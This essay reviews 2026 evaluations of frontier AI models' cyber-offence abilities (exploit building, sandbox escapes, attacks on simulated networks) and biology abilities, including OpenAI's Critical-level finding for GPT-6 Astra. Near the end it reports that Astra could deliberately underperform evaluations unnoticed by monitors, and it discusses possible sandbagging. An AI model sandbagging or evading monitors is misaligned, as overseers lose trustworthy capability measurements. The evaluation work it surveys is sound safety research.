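The results also depend on the time limit. Half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took 42.6 hours or more. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, that model would have solved fewer than half of them, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved at least half. Success rates would then have appeared to rise quickly but fairly evenly from one model to the next. With a two-hour limit, as in AgentCyberRange, all three models would have scored zero. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens. An agent that can keep trying will eventually succeed if it has any reasonable chance per hour, so generous limits tend to push success rates towards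 0% or 100%.

The change appears less extreme on other tests. On Irregular's end-to-end scenarios, the average rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain in a short time, but Sol already succeeded fairly often. The Decoder reported that Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones. Sol could therefore carry out long attacks, though not this one.

Still, the scoring cannot explain the whole gap between the two models. With 11 successes in 11 completed runs, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is unlikely to be below about 76%. If Sol had twelve attempts, its true rate is unlikely to be above about 22%. Under Ord's half-life formula, going from 22% to 76% requires a half-life about five and a half times as long. At the pace AISI estimated for security tasks in February, one doubling every 4.7 months, that increase would take nearly a year. Either progress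 had become much faster by the summer, as the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already suggested, or Astra had overcome a particular obstacle that had stopped Sol.

Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so the comparison may partly be between a cheaper and a more expensive kind of model, as well as between models of different dates. That is less likely to explain the whole difference in results, because Mythos 5, which was at the frontier in June, also failed on the same range.

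The case for a new kind of ability rests mainly on AISI's observation that the Astra models did original research during the attack. AISI has watched many models attempt its ranges, so the observation should be taken seriously. But the earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses, so models had little need to do research, and the fact that they did none does not show that they were incapable of it. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale in the spring. In one attempt GPT-5.5 failed to take over a machine with a ready-made tool, and in another it wrote its own tool and succeeded. The agents they tested also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular software.

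The most likely explanation is that an existing ability became much stronger and more reliable, and that Zero Energy happened to be hard enough to separate the models with enough of that ability from the rest. Whether the ability was new or just stronger may matter little to a defender, because the Astra models got through a hardened network either way. It matters more for forecasting, because if the models had been getting steadily closer, testers could have predicted the solution with a better measure and could hope to predict the next one.

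AISI could test this by giving Sol a much larger budget, or by revealing one part of a successful attack at a time, much as AgentCyberRange does with its hints. If Sol solved Zero Energy after a single hint, the models were closer to solving it than their scores suggest. If Sol still failed after being given most of the solution, the argument for a new kind of ability would be much stronger.

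## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

To get through Zero Energy, the Astra models had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted. Widely used software contains many of these, and exploiting them may require three different abilities: spotting a vulnerability, building an exploit for it, and chaining several exploits together. Chaining matters because browsers and operating systems have layers of defence. A browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, which is meant to keep a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over a page therefore needs another exploit to escape the sandbox.

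Many flaws are found but never turned into working exploits. One of the showcase discoveries in Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Chaining flaws together is harder still because the risk of failure grows with each step, as it does in other long tasks.

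### Where Anthropic saw the step change

AI models were already good at spotting flaws before Mythos Preview. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. But when Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn its Firefox discoveries into working exploits, it succeeded only twice.

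On the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. hugobowne's summary of the model's system card (*Section 3*) describes a test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each. If the 181 successes came from those 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%, up from 1% or less. However, the test covered only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and left out the browser's process sandbox (Rathod, 2026, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*), so none of the 181 exploits took over a normally protected browser.

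Another of Anthropic's internal tests makes it easier to compare finding flaws with exploiting them. It uses about a thousand open-source projects that already undergo constant automated testing. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters these programs, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 ten times, all against fully patched software, while Opus 4.6 never did.

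This is why Anthropic saw the step change in exploits and exploit chains. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them. Writing exploits takes scarce expertise, and the model could substitute for it. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

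### Exploit tests from outside Anthropic

In April, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly, but within weeks academic researchers had published two that were. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. These are difficult targets, and Google's own competition offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of them. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the official repair, so it needs to do little to find the flaw. Its score depends on how far it gets through 16 stages, from running the faulty code to running code of its own. A program checks each stage and changes the conditions at random, so the model cannot pass by guessing or by claiming success.

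The eight public models nearly always reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Only GPT-5.5 among them managed to run its own code, for one flaw and only in OpenAI's scaffold. In a plain scaffold, Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they include runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

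The 16 stages help answer the objection that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Cheng and colleagues found that Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to gain limited control inside V8's sandbox, which a count of finished exploits would have missed. But there was still a jump at an intermediate stage, as well as at the last one. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox for more than half of the flaws, and no other model they tested could do so reliably.

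The other academic test, ExploitGym, contains 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and many smaller programs. The standard version allows two hours per flaw and switches off several defences. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Both models sometimes broke in through a different flaw, and counting those cases raises the totals to 226 and 36.

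Cheng and colleagues also updated an Anthropic test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the attacks. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. The dollar figure probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because contracts hold very different sums and one extra success can change the total a lot.

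Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit-building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models performing equally, partly because they used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because the tests were nearly saturated. The combined estimate is good evidence of a trend break in building exploits, though the size of the break is quite uncertain.

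There is less evidence about chaining flaws together. ExploitBench and ExploitGym mostly measure what a model can do with one flaw at a time. For chains, Anthropic relied on individual cases. In one, Mythos Preview joined four flaws into an exploit that escaped a browser's sandboxes. In another, it combined several Linux flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues give no success rate for chains and no matching set of attempts by Opus 4.6, so the cases show that Mythos Preview could chain flaws, but not how reliably or how much better than its predecessor.

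### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the limited release on 7 April. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

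Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to fix important software first. Carlini and colleagues thought that defenders would eventually benefit more than attackers, as they had from earlier automated testing tools, but that attackers might have the advantage during the transition. Before releasing a model of this class more widely, Anthropic also wanted to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks, became available to download about six months later.

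Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every major browser and operating system. The total then depended mostly on the model's own assessments. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from this that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. But it sent the contractors the most serious-looking reports first, so the 198 may not be representative. Outsiders could check few of the rest because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the unfixed ones.

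Some of the discoveries were certainly real flaws that had survived years of scrutiny. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced this finding and several dozen others.

### AISLE's objection

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight recovered the whole analysis.

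Fort argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. A good system chooses which code to examine, checks the model's reports and discards the bad ones. If the model is cheap, the system can examine all the code. As evidence, AISLE could cite the more than 180 externally confirmed flaws its system had found in over 30 projects since mid-2025, using models from several companies. If Fort is right, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview kept much less out of attackers' reach than the announcement implied.

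The main reply is that recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also points out that AISLE's prompts contained hints, including one about the behaviour that caused the OpenBSD flaw. It describes an experiment by Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning products. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities without hints. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

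Semgrep's test was fairly close to Anthropic's method, which also pointed each agent at a particular file. But Anthropic needed about a thousand runs across OpenBSD to find the flaw, and nobody has published how often Mythos Preview finds it when pointed at the right file. A limited number of failures by other models is therefore weak evidence about what they could find with Anthropic's budget.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the small models. Fort gave six of them the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. If one function in a thousand were vulnerable, and a model flagged every vulnerable function and two thirds of the sound ones, only about one warning in 670 would be real. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function, which closely resembles the broken one, but the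 rate would have to be far lower before a person could check every warning. Fort took the result as further evidence that the surrounding system is essential.

AISLE's experiments provide much less evidence about exploits. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got some plausible plans, but did not have them build or run anything. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show open models discovering and exploiting a flaw on their own, and that the inventive part of building exploits may be what distinguishes models like Mythos Preview.

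AISLE and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the argument. Customers have less reason to buy AISLE's product if they believe that only a restricted model can find serious flaws, and Anthropic sells access to Mythos models. Besides its small-model experiments, AISLE can point to results from curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data. When curl's maintainers had Mythos Preview examine their code, it found one low-severity vulnerability. Fort reported in the discussion below the reply to AISLE that AISLE's system then found six more there, all of which received official vulnerability numbers.

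AISLE is therefore at least partly right about finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can still save maintainers a lot of work, but it is a smaller change than the one in building exploits, on which AISLE's evidence has little bearing.

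### OpenAI's evidence on Astra

By the summer, ExploitBench was becoming too easy as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% in OpenAI's version of the test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt ends with the model running its own code, so a perfect score is less demanding than it sounds. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts at each of the 41 flaws would have an even chance of scoring 100%.

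OpenAI also suspected contamination, because the flaws, fixes and some exploits had been public for a long time. In one example from OpenAI's system card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one by its identification number, and used that to complete the task. This took skill, but it isn't evidence that the model could exploit the assigned flaw.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The table compares the two models on this and other tests. The last row comes from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, and its percentages are calculated from the number of challenges solved.

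| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 older V8 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 programs like those in OpenAI's systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
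| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and devices | 15% | 38% |

Differences between the two tests, as well as contamination, could explain Astra's drop from 100% to 39%. The older test gives credit for partial progress, while the newer one counts only full exploits, which OpenAI warns may be impossible for some of the 20 flaws. The comparison between models is more useful, though Sol's 5.5% is too low because it repeatedly reached the 300-turn limit. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, so Astra was about three and a half times as successful, rather than seven times.

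The scores also fit the pattern Anthropic described in April. Between Sol and Astra, the odds of success rose about 1.5-fold at finding flaws in browser engines and about fivefold at exploiting recent ones, even when using Sol's better score. ExploitGym shows a smaller improvement in exploit-building. However, its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the standard setup, so a score of 42.4% may be roughly two thirds of the maximum.

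During the test on recent flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. A model cannot have memorised how to exploit a flaw that nobody has published. Sandbox Bench also largely rules out memorisation, because all but one of its 22 challenges involve a zero-day. Astra solved ten of them and Sol solved one.

The most direct evidence came from longer work on a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well protected. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were instructed not to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual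 protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from ordinary user access to full control within 12 hours.

These cases cover all three abilities, since Astra found the flaws, built the exploits and, in the browser case, chained them. But OpenAI published two successes without reporting how many times Astra failed on comparable targets. It also withheld the products' names to protect their users, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

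### The decision that Astra was Critical

OpenAI had to judge this evidence against the cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

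The zero-day condition requires breadth and independence, so success against only one product, or with an expert's hints, would not meet it. The attack condition requires the model to invent a strategy and carry it out. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it can automate either attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice. The difference between High and Critical thus depends on words like "many", "hardened" and "novel", which OpenAI's framework does not quantify.

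On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests. In response, OpenAI isolated test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's parameters and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

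OpenAI published the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after running more tests and delaying parts of Astra's development and release. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, and initially limited its most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI did not say which condition its finding rested on, but its explanation closely follows the zero-day condition. It said Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The expert-led work is the best evidence for that condition, followed by the zero-days found by Irregular and in Sandbox Bench. ExploitBench is weaker evidence because the model is told where the flaw is. The September evidence for the attack condition was weaker and came mainly from Irregular's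 simulated operations, in which Astra's average success rate was 59%. Outside support for that condition came in December, when AISI reported the Zero Energy results.

Irregular's other results make it less clear whether the zero-day condition is met. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, and it found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser challenge Irregular describes, for example, the sandbox was off.

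OpenAI's experts did see Astra defeat hardened targets, perhaps because they gave it web access, dozens of helper agents and more than a day to work. The two sets of results are compatible, but together they better support the claim that Astra can defeat "some hardened systems" than the claim that it can defeat "many". OpenAI's finding is reasonable as a precautionary judgement, especially as the threshold concerns what a model can do with the right tools, but it goes somewhat beyond the published evidence if the zero-day condition is read literally.

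Both companies also chose many of the tests they used to judge their own models. Anthropic designed the Firefox test, and OpenAI selected the 20 recent flaws and employed the experts who supervised the browser work. A dramatic result is good publicity for a model, though a Critical finding also obliges OpenAI to pay for stronger safeguards and accept delays. Outsiders can partly check the zero-day results, because the maintainers who receive the reports can confirm for themselves that a flaw exists.

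## Biology tests of knowledge, planning and data analysis

Checking a biological answer may take weeks of laboratory work, unlike checking a reported software flaw, so most biology tests compare a model's work with what experts wrote or with existing laboratory results. This works well for questions with settled answers, but less well for decisions on which competent biologists might disagree.

### From exam questions to whole studies

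The tests can be ordered roughly by how many decisions they leave to the model. The first are questions that require specialist knowledge. Next are troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed experiment and ask the model to work out why it failed. In protocol tasks, the model writes a complete experimental plan. In the last group, an agent interprets raw data, chooses the next experiment or repeats the whole analysis behind a published paper. The later tasks are closer to a researcher's job, but they aren't always harder.

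Most early biology tests covered simpler skills. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) introduced 2,457 questions in eight categories because most scientific tests at the time measured knowledge rather than the tasks that research requires. Developers still use tests of simpler skills to assess danger. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists separate tests of knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting.

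### Models overtake the experts

Models passed human experts early on the less demanding tests. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions covering experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38%. Models first beat that score at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. In troubleshooting, the best models of 2025 scored up to 90% higher than experts.

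The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and several partners introduced in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology labs, and many include images. To get credit for a question, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the expert baseline of 21.6% given by SecureBio. The experts faced the same all-or-nothing format, which lowers everyone's scores, so their baseline does not mean that virologists give bad advice about 80% of the time.

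Agents also did well on some tasks that combine biology with software. In *ABC-Bench*, every agent outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. In laboratory checks, a robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The agents were weaker on a task that required new reasoning rather than published knowledge. AISI found a similar limit in late 2025. Agents could retrieve the parts for a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design a whole one, making errors such as joining the parts in the wrong order.

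### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

These results led Anthropic and OpenAI to tighten their safeguards in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which requires stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. That level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but, unlike with every earlier model, could not clearly rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

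The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects the limits of the evidence as well as the model's abilities. A test can rule out a danger by showing that a model fails at something the danger requires. For example, a model that gets basic laboratory questions wrong is unlikely to be a useful guide for a novice. If a model answers those questions better than experts do, the test no longer offers that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a novice would succeed either. The novice would still have to find materials, handle them correctly and notice when the model was wrong. Tests of the model alone don't measure whether novices can do this, so researchers also run laboratory trials with them.

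A developer can also become unable to rule out a danger because its tests are too easy. Two companies with identical models could reasonably reach different decisions if only one had a test hard enough for its model to fail. The decisions of 2025 therefore show when existing tests could no longer rule out a danger, but they are poor evidence of when, or whether, a dangerous ability appeared.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI could settle such a doubt within weeks, because its testers could watch Astra break into real software. No responsible tester could run the equivalent test in biology. The biology rating is also too coarse to show the improvements between models. According to the system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both GPT-6.2 models are rated High in biology, the level OpenAI had already given its agent sixteen months earlier.

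### Reading raw data

Researchers built harder tests because the old ones could no longer show the models' limits. For its November test, BioBasicsBench, OpenAI worked with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes. The test has 100 routine laboratory tasks taken from real experiments. An agent might receive a photograph of a gel (which separates DNA fragments by size) or of a plate of bacterial colonies, a microscope image, or instrument readings. The agent has to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

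DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. A student could make either mistake, and neither comes from a lack of biological knowledge. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score did not make Astra's laboratory judgement reliable.

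Still, this was a big improvement between models released about two months apart. Converted to odds, Astra's score was about 2.6 times Sol's. The same calculation gives 1.7 for ExploitGym, a test of building exploits. The comparison is rough because average points and success rates are different quantities, but it counts against the idea that models improved rapidly in security and not at all in biology.

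Scores on data analysis depend heavily on how open-ended the task is. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* introduced a test in which agents investigate real biological datasets. On the November leaderboard in Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81.1%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were within two points of it, so the test hardly separates the leading models.

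*Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (OpenAI, 2026) reports much lower scores on a test where an agent must decide whether a pattern is biology or noise, whether the data can answer the question, and how each result should affect the next step. The best score in June was 28.7%, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. OpenAI used synthetic data, so the designers know what they put into it and a program can grade the agent's conclusion.

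*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is a broader test from the same month, with 750 tasks written by experts. The best model passed 36.1% of the tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model. A pass requires 70% of the points for a task, so a model that earned 65% on every task would have a pass rate of zero. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes the models as relatively strong at combining and communicating information and at interpreting well-structured evidence.

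### Choosing the next experiment

Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tests this skill with 20 tasks built from the private records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent sees only the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and it must commit to a next step. Its answer is graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

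GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. Agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The agents also tended to fail the same criteria. All five failed 182 of the 406 (45%). If their failures had been independent, all five would have failed only about 15%. Some of the overlap must come from hard criteria, but it also means that checking one model's work with another may not catch the first one's mistakes.

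In one task, a compound had triggered an unusually strong early response in cells that later died, and nobody had tested whether that response caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. They tried such hints on five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. Astra then got all five right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%.

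Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. The hints contained no biological facts, which supports this conclusion, although each hinted task was run only once. But whoever wrote the hints had already identified the consideration that mattered most, and that is a large part of experimental judgement. A biologist who knows what to ask could therefore get much more from Astra than its score suggests, while a novice probably could not.

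The low scores should be read with caution because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model could solve easily, so the test was bound to be hard for models. The answer key also reflects one laboratory's decision, and another competent laboratory might have decided differently. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data and has an interest in showing that models need it. The gap between interpreting and choosing is more convincing than the overall score because it appears within one test and one grading method.

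### Repeating a study's analysis

Agents do better when a person has made the main decisions. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes a test of this arrangement from Edison Scientific, which builds AI systems for research. Each of the 20 tasks comes from a published computational biology paper. The agent receives the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), the research objective and a general plan of the methods. It must analyze the data and produce 4 to 14 results, such as a table of genes whose activity changed. A program compares these with the published versions.

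The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results on average. Three others, including the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 46% or 47%. With only 20 tasks, such small differences mean little. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525. Koch published the scores in August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

FutureHouse found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 17% of the questions in the original BixBench, and GPT-4o 9%. Those questions required much shorter analyses, comparable to single steps in the new test. Agents can now carry out many such steps in a row, though not reliably.

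Errors on these long tasks compounded less than the p^n formula predicts. Across all models, agents correctly produced 30% of the results that came directly from the raw data and 24% of those that needed three or more stages of analysis. If each stage had independently succeeded 30% of the time, only about 3% of three-stage results would have been correct. Agents that handled the raw data correctly usually seem to have completed the later stages too. Weak agents often stopped early or kept retrying the same failed step, so they missed both early and late results.

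The best agent's score of 48% probably understates how much of its work was sound. An agent can lose credit for a valid analysis that differs from the published one, and some of the published results may contain errors. Koch specified the methods in each task to limit the first problem, so the test does not measure whether an agent would choose a sensible analysis by itself, which is where LabBench found the greatest weakness.

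The table lists the newer tests alongside the Virology Capabilities Test. The tests have different scoring rules, so a higher percentage on one does not mean it is easier than another.

| Test | What the model does | Best score | Date of result (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers expert questions on laboratory problems | About 61% | December |
| BioMysteryBench | Investigates a real dataset | 81.1% | November |
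| BioBasicsBench | Interprets routine laboratory data | 66.7% | November |
| BixBench3 | Repeats a published analysis from a plan | 48% | August |
| LabBench | Chooses the next step in a real project | 40.8% | September |
| LifeSciBench | Completes varied research tasks | 36.1% | June |
| GeneBench-Pro | Draws conclusions from ambiguous data | 31.5% | June |

### SecureBio and OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra

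SecureBio's December assessment covers knowledge and agentic tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored almost the same on a revised version that leaves fewer shortcuts to the right answer, so test-taking tricks are unlikely to explain its lead over experts. The model also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

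GPT-6.2 Astra was strong as an agent but not consistently better than its predecessor. SecureBio had a variant without biological safeguards rebuild published AI tools from the scientific papers. The rebuilt tools reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, so some outperformed the originals. On a test of evading the safety screening of DNA orders, the same variant scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

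SecureBio considered its most important finding to be that an early variant, tested with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in the screening test, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant after SecureBio reported this, and every version with the full safeguards refused every request. For a member of the public, a change in how often the model refuses could matter more than a three-point difference on a knowledge test.

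OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. Mowshowitz summarises the system card as showing slightly lower scores on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for Critical. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to engineer or produce a threat from start to finish without human involvement. Knowledge questions are little use for assessing either ability.

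OpenAI has therefore begun to test scientific creativity and independence more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. That is too few to measure a small improvement, since an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. In another, the model invents new methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In a third, the model independently carries out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this simulation would be concerning.

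OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would come up with new threats. They found that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. The experts deliberately gave short, open prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. Given how much one sentence helped Astra in LabBench, specialists who steered the model might have got more from it. The findings are therefore good evidence that the model does not readily invent threats on its own, but they tell us less about what a skilled team could do with it.

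Anthropic's and OpenAI's models perform at about the same level on the tests that include both companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are together at the top of SecureBio's virology chart. On LabBench, Claude Opus 5.5 almost tied with GPT-6 Astra but took a median of 35 minutes per task, compared with five for GPT-6 Astra.

Flat scores could also come from a model that deliberately underperforms. Mowshowitz raised this worry about the GPT-6.2 biology results because the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. Nobody has published evidence that either model did this unprompted in a biology test. One would also expect small score changes in both directions from a new model of similar ability.

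### Why biology looks more gradual

AISI's and SecureBio's December findings differ partly because the two organisations compared different pairs of models. The leap on AISI's Zero Energy range was from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, whereas SecureBio's closest comparison was between the two Astra models, which were released two and a half months apart. On BioBasicsBench, which compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the gain in biology was also large.

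Models had also passed the most meaningful milestone on the tests of knowledge years earlier, when they first outscored specialists, so no later gain could do so, however large. The gains look steady. The best virology score rose by about 0.9 points a month from o3's 43.8% in April 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%. It rose by about 1.2 points a month between the two Astra models, which is not a clear departure from that pace.

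Scoring also affects whether gains look sudden. An agent either takes over a simulated network or fails, while most of the newer biology tests average many partial results. If an agent had to get every result in a BixBench3 task right, scores would be far lower today and might later jump. Few biology tasks have a natural end point that a program can recognise.

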